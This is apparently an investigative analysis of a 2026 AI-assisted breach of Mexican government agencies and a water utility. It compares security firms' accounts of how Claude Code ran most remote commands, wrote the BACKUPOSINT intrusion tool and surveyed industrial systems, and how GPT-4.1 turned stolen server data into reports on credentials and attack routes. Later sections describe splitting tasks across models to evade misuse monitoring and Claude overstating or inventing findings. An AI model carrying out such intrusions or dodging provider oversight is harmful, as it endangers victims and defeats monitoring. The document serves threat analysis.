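Dragos judged that Claude did not provide new capabilities specific to industrial control systems (ICS) or operational technology (OT). It said the same of AI in general, writing that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities". Claude contributed by applying known techniques quickly and recognising a target.

The Monterrey case supports the first judgment much better than the second. Claude never got past the login page, so it couldn't try anything on a pump controller. The files therefore show that it used no new industrial technique, but not that it was unable to produce one. For the broader claim, Dragos relied on its other investigations, in which it had not seen attackers with the kind of autonomous AI that people feared.

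That was in May 2026, and the evidence changed over the following months. In August the NSA, CISA and other agencies issued an advisory about attacks on industrial controllers, the small computers that operate machinery, according to *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026). In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described a report showing that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers of the kind that water utilities use. By October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) had reported new research.

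None of this contradicts what Dragos found about Monterrey. In August, experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) said AI wasn't fundamentally changing how hackers break into these systems. They thought it reduced the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, which is close to Dragos's finding. But Dragos's statement about "current" models describes the spring of 2026 and shouldn't be quoted as if it still held.

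### Assistant or executor?

The firms describe Claude's role differently. Check Point Research calls Claude Code "the interactive exploitation assistant", and Dragos calls Claude "the primary technical executor". Trend Micro says the operator used the agent "primarily as an assistant" and supervised it.

Much of the difference between the Dragos and Trend Micro accounts is one of emphasis. Dragos describes who did the technical work, and Trend Micro describes who was in charge. Dragos also says that the operator "tasked" Claude with the survey in Monterrey, and Trend Micro's list of tasks includes almost every stage of an intrusion, so neither firm's evidence contradicts the other's description.

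Dragos and Trend Micro may also have chosen different words because they read different files. Dragos worked mostly from scripts, which show what Claude produced but not how often somebody corrected it. Trend Micro read conversations, where the corrections are visible.

Dragos's phrase also distinguishes Claude from the GPT models, which processed data. OpenAI made the same distinction when it told Infosecurity Magazine that the campaign "was carried out using non-OpenAI models". OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement fits what Dragos found.

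The reports differ more substantially on how much initiative Claude took. Trend Micro describes an operator who interrupted the agent whenever it went off course, while Dragos describes an agent that picked out a target nobody had mentioned. Both could be accurate. The conversations Trend Micro studied end on January 4, and the Monterrey intrusion probably came later, when the operator may have trusted Claude more. Alternatively, the operator may have behaved the same way throughout, stopping Claude when it wasted time and letting it continue when a detour looked promising.

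Check Point's company blog is harder to reconcile with the other accounts because Check Point writes that work which once needed a skilled team "was handled automatically, in a loop, across weeks". Individual tasks did run in a loop, but the operator typed an average of 32 prompts per session, so the campaign as a whole did not run by itself. Trend Micro's description of a supervised agent is more reliable, since Check Point had no evidence of its own on this breach.

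Later cases come closer to what Check Point described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that in most of the operations it covers, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The operator in the Mexican breach was much more involved than the people behind the campaign against retailers, where Sela found three agent systems running almost the entire attack unattended.

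## What did OpenAI's GPT-4.1 do with the stolen data?

GPT-4.1 read technical information from servers inside the tax authority, SAT, and turned it into reports that helped the operator decide where to go next in the network. A custom program sent the information through OpenAI's API and stored the answers. According to SOCRadar, this produced 2,597 structured reports on 305 internal servers. No published account describes GPT-4.1 running commands on a victim's machine, as Claude Code did.

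### How the analysis worked

The program collected information from a server the operator had already reached, sent it to GPT-4.1 and saved the reply in a fixed format. According to SOCRadar, the information covered the server's running programs, open network ports, settings, passwords and other credentials, and SSH keys, which are files that let someone log in to another machine without a password.

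The reports described how the servers were set up, according to Hackread. Portnox says they also included possible routes of attack and a score for how useful each system would be in reaching others. This fits what Gambit's Curtis Simpson said about the reports in February.

For example, an unimportant-looking server might hold a saved password for a large database elsewhere. A person searching by hand could easily miss it among thousands of other lines. A report in a fixed format would list the password in the same place every time, so the operator could compare hundreds of servers without learning how each one worked.

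Dragos found that the output was in Spanish. This suggests that the operator meant to read at least some of it, since another AI system could have used English just as well.

Hackread says the program is 17,550 lines long, far more than it would need just to send data to a model and save the answers. It has the same name as the one that Dragos says Claude wrote, which also mapped networks, collected passwords and searched databases. The analysis was therefore probably one function of a much larger tool.

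### What the figures count

The 2,597 reports average about 8.5 per server, so the program can't have produced the same number for every server. It may have written a separate report for each kind of information it found, or gone back to some servers as the operator collected more, in which case many of the reports could be near-duplicates. The published accounts don't explain the ratio, so the total isn't a reliable count of separate discoveries.

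SOCRadar places all 305 servers at SAT, so the figures describe only one of the nine victims. The operator may also have used GPT-4.1 elsewhere, because Dragos found the same program while investigating the Monterrey water utility, but there is no published count of reports for any other agency.

The best-known totals for the campaign also leave out GPT-4.1's work. The 1,088 prompts and the resulting commands come from the Claude Code sessions. If each report took one request, the program sent GPT-4.1 more than twice as many requests as the operator typed prompts to Claude. Live Science conflates the two models' work when it says the attackers used their thousand-odd prompts "to sort through the huge pile of files and decide what to steal".

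### Server data or citizens' records?

Press accounts differ on what data GPT-4.1 analysed. Live Science says it helped "make sense of the stolen documents", which sounds like tax files or birth certificates. Paganini says more vaguely that the operator used it to analyse stolen data. In *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities*, Apostol (2026) says the analysis helped the operator identify and extract valuable information, which could mean such documents or another kind of data.

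The stolen data given to GPT-4.1 was probably server data. SOCRadar and Live Science both drew on Gambit's full report, but SOCRadar lists the kinds of information given to the model, while Live Science describes them only in general terms. Hackread and Portnox also describe an analysis of systems. None of these accounts mentions a report about any particular citizen or group of citizens.

The number of records also makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 worked through SAT's taxpayer data. Each report would have had to cover about 75,000 of the 195 million records. Even at 300 characters per record, that is more than 22 million characters, several times what GPT-4.1 can take in with one request. The operator would have had little reason to try, because taxpayer records are already in a database, where an ordinary search can find every company in a given city within seconds. A language model is much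 more useful for reading server settings, which come in dozens of formats.

The phrase "stolen data" probably causes much of the confusion, because it covers both passwords copied from a SAT server and taxpayers' addresses. Check Point Research's phrase, "harvested server data", is clearer. Some personal information may still have reached OpenAI, because settings files often contain employees' names or email addresses, but this would have been incidental.

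GPT-4.1 analysed servers while the operator was still choosing which systems to enter, so its work was part of the intrusion even though it only produced text. Sorting citizens' records, by contrast, would have come after the theft.

### The February and April versions

The first news story, a February Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, described OpenAI's role differently, saying that the operator turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. The automated program became widely known only after Gambit published its full report in April.

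| | Bloomberg's story, February | Gambit's full report, April, as others summarise it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI system named | ChatGPT | GPT-4.1, through the API |
| When the operator used it | When Claude had trouble or needed more information | As a program collected data from servers |
| What it provided | Advice on moving through networks, which credentials particular systems required, and the likelihood of detection | Structured reports on servers, their credentials and their value as routes to other systems |
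| Amount of output | "Thousands of detailed reports", if Simpson meant OpenAI's system | 2,597 reports on 305 servers |

Gambit had described the analysis from the beginning, in February. Briefly's news digest *Hackers Weaponize Claude Code in Mexican Government Cyberattack* reproduces more of the statement in which Gambit called AI "the operational team", including that the attacker used OpenAI's model "to analyze data and accelerate the attack execution". Paganini and Apostol both named GPT-4.1 in this role in the first two days of March. Gambit's April report added the program and the figures.

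Paganini's article contains both versions. In one paragraph the operator uses GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data, and in a later one the operator switches to ChatGPT for guidance because Claude has stopped being helpful. Paganini doesn't say whether these were separate activities. Several other outlets repeated the advice version, but they add little support for it because Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* summarised Bloomberg's reporting, and VentureBeat credited Bloomberg for its account of the breach.

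### One use or two?

The two accounts probably describe mostly the same work. The reports' contents closely match two of Bloomberg's three kinds of advice, on moving through networks and on credentials. A report that scores a server as a route to other machines is advice about moving through a network, even if nobody asked a question.

Simpson's February quote about "thousands of detailed reports" also fits the 2,597 reports that Gambit later counted. News outlets disagreed about which system Simpson meant. Security Boulevard inserted "[ChatGPT]" as the subject, while VentureBeat placed the quote directly after a passage about Claude, which made it look as if Claude had written the reports. Bloomberg's story has the quote after its paragraph on ChatGPT, and the reports Gambit counted came from GPT-4.1, so Security Boulevard was probably right that the system was OpenAI's but wrong to call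 it ChatGPT.

Some of Bloomberg's description doesn't fit an automated program. A program working through servers has no reason to wait until Claude gets stuck, as a person looking for a second opinion would. The summaries of the April report also don't mention estimates of the chance of detection, although the reports could have included them. The operator may therefore also have asked an OpenAI model occasional questions.

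Unit 42 offers weak support for this, describing attackers who used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to troubleshoot problems. But it was summarising both Gambit's report and CloudSEK's report on later activity, so it isn't clear how much of the description applies to the breach of the nine agencies.

### Did the operator use ChatGPT at all?

The published evidence doesn't show that the operator used ChatGPT rather than an OpenAI model through the API. Gambit gave Bloomberg a transcript of a conversation with Claude, but none of the accounts quotes one with ChatGPT. The name "ChatGPT" is weak evidence on its own, because SOCRadar credits "ChatGPT" with the analysis and then specifies the GPT-4.1 API in the next sentence, and Live Science uses both names for what appears to be the same system. Bloomberg may also have used "ChatGPT" to mean a model reached through the API.

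The lack of a ChatGPT transcript isn't strong evidence that the operator didn't use ChatGPT, either. Gambit worked from files the operator had left exposed. A program that saves its reports leaves such files, but a conversation on the ChatGPT website normally stays in the user's OpenAI account. Gambit might therefore have found traces only of the program even if the operator had used both.

OpenAI could probably determine from its records which product the operator used, but its February statement referred only to "models" and "tools". The bans on the operator's accounts don't identify the product either, because API customers also have accounts.

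The difference between the products matters most for how much work the operator had to do. To get the same reports from ChatGPT by hand, the operator would have had to paste in the data and save the answer 2,597 times, which would take about 87 hours at two minutes each.

### How useful were the reports?

Gambit counted the reports, but none of the accounts based on its work gives the number that were correct. GPT-4.1 probably made few mistakes when copying passwords from settings files. Judging whether a server offered a good route to another machine was harder, because GPT-4.1 had only the information that the program had collected. That information might not have shown that a password had expired or that a firewall blocked the connection. Because the reports had a fixed format, poor guesses would have been hard to distinguish from good ones.

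The operator's success at SAT doesn't show whether the reports were good. The operator moved freely through SAT's network, as one would expect with good reports, but had credentials for the whole network and may have been able to reach many of the servers without much analysis.

The number of reports the operator read is also unknown. At five minutes each, reading all of them would have taken about 216 hours, or roughly 31 hours a week for seven weeks. The operator was attacking eight other agencies during that time, so reading every report seems unlikely. It would have been more practical to look only at the highest-scoring servers, or to leave some of the reading to Claude, which received findings from the reports.

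It is even less certain how many of the reports led to action. The operator typed fewer than half as many prompts to Claude as there were reports, and those prompts covered all nine victims. Most reports therefore can't have had their own prompt, although a single prompt could have drawn on dozens of them. Finding the number would require matching each report's recommendations with what the operator and Claude later did on the same server. Gambit may be able to do this, since it recovered both the reports and the command records, but the published accounts don't include such a comparison.

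## How were the two AI systems connected, and how clean was the split?

The published accounts describe a cycle. The operator got into a server with Claude Code's help. A program then collected technical information from the server and sent it to GPT-4.1, which wrote structured reports. These reports became the basis for new Claude tasks, which could lead to access to more servers. The accounts differ mainly over who or what turned the reports into tasks.

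OpenAI has confirmed part of this. After Dragos published its findings in May, OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine it was aware that the GPT-4.1 API "was used in parallel" to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. OpenAI may have been repeating what Gambit had told it, but it could also check its own records, so its statement is the best support for GPT-4.1's role from outside Gambit's investigation. The statement doesn't cover what happened to the reports afterwards, which OpenAI would have had no way to see.

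The work could have run both "in parallel" and as a "cycle". GPT-4.1 couldn't analyse a server until the operator had reached it, but with hundreds of servers, the program could work through one group while the operator and Claude attacked another. None of the accounts gives times for both kinds of work, so it is unclear how much they overlapped.

### Who passed the reports to Claude?

| Source | Description of the last step | Who or what carried it out |
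|---|---|---|
| Check Point, company blog | One system was "feeding instructions back into the first", and the work ran "automatically, in a loop" | The AI systems, by implication |
| Check Point Research, digest | GPT output "was then used to task new Claude sessions" | Not stated |
| SOCRadar | The attacker "could then feed findings from one workflow into the other" | The operator |
| Live Science | The hackers "fed those reports back to Claude" | The hackers |
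| Gambit's Curtis Simpson, in Claims Journal | The reports told "the human operator" what to attack next | A person, at least as the reader |

A person probably passed the reports on. Only Check Point's blog post suggests otherwise, and the digest it summarises doesn't describe this step as automatic. Simpson's quote is better evidence because his company, Gambit, had the operator's files. Gambit was also promoting the idea that AI had acted as "the operational team", so it had little reason to invent a human intermediary.

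The number of sessions is also evidence against an automatic loop. If tasks for new sessions came from the reports, as Check Point Research describes, the 34 recorded sessions allow at most 33 rounds of the cycle. Software that started a session whenever GPT-4.1 flagged a promising server would probably have produced hundreds of sessions. The operator could also have added findings during a session, which would allow more rounds, but each addition would have required a prompt.

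This isn't proof, because a prompt typed by a person may look the same in a log as one submitted by a program. The timing of the prompts would help tell them apart, since a person needs time to read, think and sleep. Gambit logged the prompts individually and may be able to check the timing, but the public summaries don't include that analysis.

Check Point's description fits both Claude's work within a session and the program's exchanges with GPT-4.1, since neither needed a person at every step. The operator therefore most likely ran two automated processes with a person between them.

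It is unclear how much the operator contributed. The operator might have read a report closely, rejected half of its suggestions and written Claude a careful prompt. Or the operator might have told Claude to read a folder of reports and start with the best target. A person links the two models in both cases, but in the second the models make most of the decisions. Live Science wrote that the hackers gave Claude the reports "to learn from", which sounds closer to the second case but is too brief to settle the question.

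### Why it matters who closed the cycle

If the two systems had directed each other, they could have chosen targets and attacked them while the operator slept. Claude could have acted directly on a mistake by GPT-4.1, with nobody there to notice. The breach would also be evidence that two commercial models could sustain an intrusion into a government network for weeks without human direction.

One person using two tools would be less dramatic than the automatic loop Check Point describes, because the operator's time would limit the pace and a person would decide whether to follow each recommendation. It would also be easier to copy. An attacker would need only access to both services and the patience to carry findings between them, not a reliable way for one AI to control another. Check Point's guess that others are replicating the design is therefore more plausible if its description of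 an automatic loop is wrong.

The attacks on online retailers that Sela described in September were much closer to an automatic loop, with AI agents working on up to tens of companies a day.

### Who wrote the program that linked them?

Claude very probably wrote the program that sent the stolen data to GPT-4.1. The program in Gambit's report is called BACKUPOSINT, and Dragos says Claude wrote and named a program called BACKUPOSINT. Hackread gives the full file name as BACKUPOSINT.py, which also appears in the caption of a Dragos figure reproduced in VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems at a Mexican water*.

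Dragos worked on material from Gambit's investigation, and the programs the two firms describe have the same name and almost the same length, so they are very likely the same program. The small difference in length could come from rounding, or the firms may have described different versions, since SecurityWeek reports that Claude kept refining the program in response to the attacker's feedback.

This argument has one gap: Dragos's public list of the program's functions doesn't mention a connection to OpenAI. The operator could have written that part, or added it to a copy that Dragos didn't examine. But Dragos credits Claude with the whole program, and connecting a program to an API is a routine job for a coding agent, so the operator had little reason to do it by hand.

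Live Science says the attackers built the tool. That hardly contradicts Dragos, because people often say they built a program when an AI wrote the code at their request.

Claude may also have influenced what GPT-4.1 looked for. To get thousands of reports in the same format, a program has to send the model much the same instructions each time, such as which details to extract and how to score a server. Whoever wrote the program probably wrote those instructions too. If that was Claude, the operator may still have dictated what to ask. None of the published accounts reproduces the instructions.

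The operator presumably supplied the access to an OpenAI account that the program needed. It is unclear who first suggested using OpenAI's model, so Claude did not necessarily recruit another AI on its own initiative.

### Did one AI attack while the other analysed?

Claude, not GPT-4.1, did the hands-on work. Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote command execution to Claude, and the rest more likely came from the operator or ordinary scripts than from GPT-4.1.

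Claude also did a lot of analysis, including the survey of the Monterrey water utility's network, so the split between the two systems was not clean. The caption of another Dragos figure in VPN Central says Claude identified the login page of the server linked to the utility's industrial systems as "the most promising next step". GPT-4.1's reports on the tax authority's servers served the same purpose.

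VPN Central also says Claude's password lists for the utility included credentials gathered earlier in the campaign. This could be an example of the cycle, with GPT-4.1 finding the passwords and Claude trying them. But Claude also collected passwords itself and kept notes between sessions, so it may not have needed GPT-4.1 to find them.

Claude also advised on the choice of victims. According to Simpson, the operator asked Claude where else government identities were stored and which other systems to search. Answering that takes broader analysis than reading one server's settings, and an operator who used Claude only for attacks and GPT-4.1 only for analysis would have asked GPT-4.1.

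The split is also unclear on OpenAI's side. The February story attributed attack advice to OpenAI's model, and Simpson said the thousands of reports contained "ready-to-execute plans". He probably meant GPT-4.1's reports, in which case GPT-4.1 helped plan the attack. Dragos lists intrusion planning among Claude's tasks, so both models probably did some of the planning.

Claude did almost every kind of work in the campaign, including analysis, while GPT-4.1 did one kind of analysis in bulk. Dragos calls the two models "a coordinated capability" across the stages of the intrusion. That describes the result well enough, but it doesn't establish that the models did the coordinating.

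OpenAI's statement that non-OpenAI models carried out the campaign is fair if it means only that those models ran the commands, but misleading if it suggests that the analysis was separate from the attack.

### Why use two systems?

Claims Journal gives the only published reason for using a second model, which is that Claude had run into problems or needed more information. That reason came from Gambit, and none of the accounts quotes the operator on the subject. It would explain an occasional question to a second model, but not the automated program.

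The other possible reasons are conjecture. The simplest is that the server analysis suited an API because it meant sending thousands of similar requests, while Claude Code is designed for a person working through a task with an agent. This would explain why the operator used a program, but not why the program used OpenAI, since Anthropic also sells API access.

Cost was probably a weak reason at most. A few thousand requests to read server settings would have been fairly cheap with either company, and the price difference would have mattered little to someone stealing hundreds of millions of records.

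The operator may have given GPT-4.1 the milder work to avoid refusals, but had little need to, because Claude refused some requests and still carried out others that were far more obviously hostile. Check Point Research writes that more advanced attackers combine several models and break tasks into smaller requests that look less risky. A request to summarise a server's settings could easily look harmless, and OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that this type of analysis is "inherently dual use" and can support legitimate security work.

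Splitting the work could also have kept either company from seeing the whole campaign. If that was the aim, it worked only against OpenAI. Claude appears to have written the analysis program and later received its findings, so Anthropic's records would have covered both. A second provider would also have been only a partial backup. If Anthropic had banned the operator midway, the GPT-4.1 program could have kept writing reports, but the operator would have lost the agent that acted on them.

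EvilTokens, another case in Check Point Research's digest, shows what a more deliberate division looks like. It is a criminal service that sells tools for stealing access to business email accounts and using them for payment fraud. It assigns the work to three models:

- A small Llama model reads up to 5,000 stolen emails in batches of 250 and extracts details such as account numbers and payment deadlines.
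- A larger Llama model combines the findings and drafts fraudulent emails in the victim's writing style.
- OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translates stolen emails for criminals who don't read English.

Check Point Research thinks the developers chose each model deliberately, because the small one is cheap enough for bulk reading, the larger one reasons and imitates style better, and translation looks innocent to a company monitoring for misuse. The Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. EvilTokens uses them through a hosting company, which keeps the riskiest writing away from OpenAI's closer monitoring. The service chooses the models and moves data between them for its customers.

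The Mexican operator's choices don't follow that logic. The operator gave the most obviously criminal work to Claude, a commercial model whose maker monitors for misuse, and the milder analysis to GPT-4.1, another commercial model. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding detection would more likely have given at least some of the intrusion work to an open-weight model on their own computer. The operator may have decided that Claude's skill was worth the risk, but that wouldn't explain choosing GPT-4.1.

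The digest's other criminal case involving Claude Code shows that attackers don't need a second company's model for analysis. Bissa Scanner is a platform for breaking into large numbers of websites, with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Conventional software carries out the break-ins, and Check Point Research describes the AI as "one step back" from it. The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent program running a Claude model, to understand and repair the scanner's code and to pick out the most valuable access. Claude therefore both maintained the tools and sorted the results, and the Mexican operator could probably have used it for both jobs too.

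The remaining explanations are more mundane. The operator may already have had an OpenAI account, or may have been used to working with several models. The API key could also have been stolen. Bissa's operator and others collect such keys from compromised machines, but there is no public evidence that this happened in the Mexican case.

Another possibility is that Claude chose GPT-4.1. The model came out in April 2025 and was no longer OpenAI's newest by the time of the breach. A coding agent asked to add AI analysis to a program will often pick a model it knows from its training data, which tends to be an older one. If the operator made a general request and accepted the code Claude wrote, he or she may not have thought much about which model it used. The conversation in which Claude first added the connection would probably show who chose the model, if Gambit recovered it.

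## How much did the human operator do, and who was it?

The operator directed Claude Code closely, typing about one prompt for every five commands, and did some of the hacking by hand. Nobody has publicly identified the operator. A shared server connects the breach to other attacks on Mexican organisations, and one security firm suspects that a known hacking group carried out those attacks. These links are too weak to show who was behind the breach.

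### What the counts show

Gambit reported 1,088 prompts, 5,317 AI-executed commands and 34 sessions, an average of about 4.9 commands per prompt, 32 prompts per session and 156 commands per session.

On average, Claude ran about five commands before the operator typed something else. If each command took between ten seconds and a minute, including the time Claude needed to choose it, the operator was giving a new instruction every one to five minutes. Someone who had handed over the whole attack would not step in that often, but the operator did leave thousands of individual steps to Claude.

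The averages could hide long unsupervised runs. One prompt might have led to sixty commands, while ten others led to none because the operator was asking a question or arguing with Claude about a refusal. The length of Claude's longest run without a new prompt would better measure its autonomy, but the public summaries of Gambit's report give only totals.

The totals also don't measure difficulty or success. Listing the files in a folder counts as one command, and so does starting the download of an entire database. A failed password guess counts as much as a successful one. Prompts range from "continue" to several pages of instructions.

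Much of the operator's work would not appear in these numbers, because reading GPT-4.1's reports, running scanning tools and typing commands by hand all happened outside the Claude sessions. Trend Micro found that the operator had also given the agent access to a search engine for internet-connected devices and a database of known software flaws. Setting this up may have taken few prompts or none, but it made many of Claude's later commands more useful.

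One person could have done the logged work, even with a good deal of reading and manual work on top. At a minute each, 5,317 commands would take about 89 hours, or less than 13 hours a week over seven weeks.

### What the 75% figure measures

Gambit estimates that Claude Code generated and executed about 75% of the remote command execution. This estimate doesn't cover the rest of the attack, which included choosing victims, writing tools, analysing servers and forging documents.

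Some summaries are unclear about what the percentage measures. Live Science applies it to "remote hack activity", which sounds like most of the attack. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) says that "AI-assisted workflows" generated the commands. That could include commands that Claude drafted and the operator ran, which would mean Claude had less autonomy than if it had run them itself.

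None of these summaries explains how Gambit measured the share. The obvious method would be to compare the commands in Claude's session logs with all the remote commands in the recovered files. If Gambit did this, it may have undercounted the operator's manual commands. Claude Code records its sessions, while commands that a person types can leave patchier traces, especially if that person deletes command histories. The true share could therefore be somewhat below 75%.

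The other quarter presumably came from the operator's own typing and ordinary scripts. Expert Insights says Gambit found a combination of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation. If Gambit counted commands the same way for both figures, that quarter was at most about 1,800 commands, and probably fewer, because some of Claude's 5,317 commands must have run on the operator's own computer, for example to edit scripts.

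Claude's share of the whole attack depends on what one counts. It probably wrote well over 75% of the code, since Dragos credits it with the entire 17,000-line program used inside compromised networks. It surely made a much smaller share of the decisions about which agencies to attack and what to do with their data.

### How closely the operator watched

The best published evidence of how closely the operator supervised Claude is Trend Micro's finding that the operator interrupted and corrected it whenever it went off course. This fits the high number of prompts and suggests that the operator was often watching while Claude worked.

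The evidence from the Monterrey water utility is less clear. SecurityWeek says Claude refined its main program in response to the attacker's feedback, which implies that a person reviewed the results. But Dragos, whose findings SecurityWeek was reporting, calls it "operational feedback" in its blog post. That could also mean error messages that Claude read by itself.

The operator supervised Claude closely but didn't approve every step in advance. Claude singled out the utility's industrial server without a specific request, and it took extra steps after the operator gained control of a civil registry server. The operator seems to have set the direction and stepped in when something looked wrong, but left Claude considerable freedom within each task.

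### Comparison with GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that Check Point compared with the Mexican breach had become public about three months earlier, in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

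Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets, decided which data to take, and approved the main transitions, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it and using stolen passwords to go further. Between approvals, a custom framework divided the attack into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude.

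Two examples in Anthropic's report show an even smaller human role. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. People account for about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples. Choosing targets and building the framework may explain why the overall human share is higher, but Anthropic doesn't break down the total.

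Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak, the campaign involved several operations per second, far faster than anyone could type. This is good evidence that software was running the attack at those moments, but much weaker evidence that Claude's overall share was 80% rather than, say, 60%.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that outside experts thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated Claude's independence and played down human involvement, and that some suspected a marketing motive. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also describes doubts about how autonomous the operation was.

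The sceptics fairly complained that outsiders couldn't inspect the activity behind Anthropic's percentages. One argument in TechRadar was much weaker: that people must still have been vital because AI can't think for itself and "can only copy". By September 2026 Gambit's Eyal Sela was describing AI agents that ran almost entire attacks on online retailers unattended. That makes a high degree of autonomy much easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers for GTG-1002.

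The 75% for Mexico and the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002 measure different things. Gambit's figure is a share of remote commands, while Anthropic's is a looser estimate of all tactical work. How often a person stepped in is a better comparison. In Anthropic's examples, a person stepped in once after hours of work, whereas the operator in the Mexican breach typed a prompt for every five commands.

The pace was also very different. Claude ran an average of just over 100 commands a day in the Mexican campaign. At its peak of two operations per second, GTG-1002's framework could have run about as many operations in 45 minutes as Claude ran commands in the entire Mexican campaign. This compares a peak with an average, and an operation may not equal a command, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

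Check Point Research says the Mexican breach had a "similar architecture" to GTG-1002. Both used Claude Code and written notes to carry work between sessions, but the human role was quite different. The Mexican breach looks more like an earlier 2025 case that Anthropic called "vibe hacking", in which people directed operations throughout.

The Mexican operator may have had good reason to stay involved. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. An operator who saw the output every few minutes would catch such errors sooner than one who reviewed a report after four hours.

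The Mexican breach was therefore highly automated within individual tasks, but a person usually decided which task came next. Other attackers in the same period were less involved. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people were often overseers rather than hands-on operators in the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

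### One person or several?

Gambit and Check Point describe a single operator. Live Science cites Gambit but attributes the breach to "a small group of individuals." It may have taken the phrase from a general point about cybercrime in Gambit's report, since it also paraphrases Sela as saying that AI helps small groups work with the speed and scale of a larger crew.

Trend Micro is more cautious, referring to a "Spanish-speaking individual or group". The number of Claude accounts doesn't show how many operators there were, because people can share an account or use several. Simultaneous sessions from different places, or clear changes in spelling or vocabulary, would suggest more than one operator. Gambit may have looked for such signs, but the summaries of its report don't mention any.

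One person is still the best guess, because Gambit has seen the most material and the workload didn't require a team, but this isn't a firm finding. Someone who bought passwords from another criminal or sold the forged documents through a partner would also look like a lone operator in the Claude logs.

The operator's language is better established. SecurityWeek says the operator used Spanish consistently, and there was little reason to fake a language through more than a thousand prompts in conversations that were presumably meant to stay private. The forged Mexican tax certificates suggest that the operator knew Mexico or worked with somebody who did, which the use of Spanish alone wouldn't show.

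Dragos found no overlap with any group it was already tracking. The operator could still be known to others, because Dragos specialises in threats to industrial organisations and would be unlikely to have tracked a thief of government records.

Claims Journal reports that Gambit's researchers told Bloomberg they didn't believe a foreign government was involved, but it doesn't give their reasons. The forged tax certificates support that view, since an intelligence service would have little use for them.

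### How skilled was the operator?

The operator's skill is a poor clue to whether a government was involved. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September report concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

The published accounts also disagree about how skilled this operator was. Thomson Reuters quotes a prompt that begins "Make a Python or something like that" and says it shows "a striking lack of technical literacy". Portnox concludes from Gambit's report that AI "made a skilled attacker faster".

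The prompt is weak evidence of ignorance, because experienced programmers can be just as vague with a coding agent, which usually works out what they want. Portnox credits AI with much of the technical work, including the hidden connections into victims' networks, which makes its view hard to test.

The operator's corrections are more useful evidence, because somebody who could tell that Claude was going wrong probably understood at least the basics of breaking into networks. But they also left the records of the attack open on the internet, which is a serious mistake at any level of skill. The operator most likely had some experience of hacking, was careless about their own security, and knew little about industrial systems.

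### Was the motive money?

Check Point Research calls the operator financially motivated without giving a reason. The forged tax certificates are the best evidence of a financial motive. Expert Insights reports that they looked legitimate in manual checks but had an invalid cryptographic signature. They would therefore have been most useful for showing to someone who wouldn't verify the signature, which suggests they were meant to be sold for ordinary fraud.

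Portnox calls the system "a working document forgery service". The word "service" implies customers, but neither Portnox nor the other firms report any.

According to Thomson Reuters, the operator also used Claude to pursue the private keys for Mexico's e.firma, the electronic signature that taxpayers use on official documents. A thief with someone's key could sign documents in that person's name. Thomson Reuters describes an attempt to get the keys, which doesn't mean the operator succeeded.

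Claims Journal says the operator wanted a large number of government employees' identities, which fits a financial motive but doesn't prove one. In Live Science, Gambit's Curtis Simpson suggests the aim may have been to create fraudulent identities. But stolen employee accounts are also useful for getting into more systems, spying on officials or embarrassing the government.

Prices for similar data suggest that selling the records themselves might not have brought in much. According to CloudSEK, a group offering stolen Mexican data in 2024 asked $400 for 300,000 lines of insurance customers' data and $1,000 for more than 50 databases from servers linked to the state oil company Pemex. It then doubled the Pemex price, supposedly to put off security researchers. The tax data from the government breach was far larger, but a steady trade in forged certificates might still have been worth more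 than a single sale.

The operator may not have had a clear plan at the start. Simpson thought some of the attacks were opportunistic, because the operator asked Claude which other agencies might hold useful data. Check Point's description is probably right, but the firm inferred it from what the operator stole and built. None of the firms reports a ransom demand, a payment or a completed sale.

### Links to other attacks

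Unit 42 groups the April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation with related activity under the label CL-CRI-1131. The attackers also targeted federal ministries and city water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, and their servers remained active into June.

CloudSEK calls the same activity Operation Escaneo and dates it to 2025 and 2026, so some of it may have overlapped with the breach of the nine agencies. It attributes the operation, with medium confidence, to a group called MexicanMafia, also known as Pancho Villa.

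| Proposed link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| CL-CRI-1131 and Operation Escaneo are the same activity | Unit 42 equates them, and both firms found the same server | Strong |
| The operator behind the nine-agency breach also took part in this activity | Another shared server, similar targets and use of AI | Moderate |
| MexicanMafia was behind Operation Escaneo | CloudSEK's medium-confidence judgment | Weak to moderate |
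| MexicanMafia was behind the nine-agency breach | The two previous links combined | Weak |

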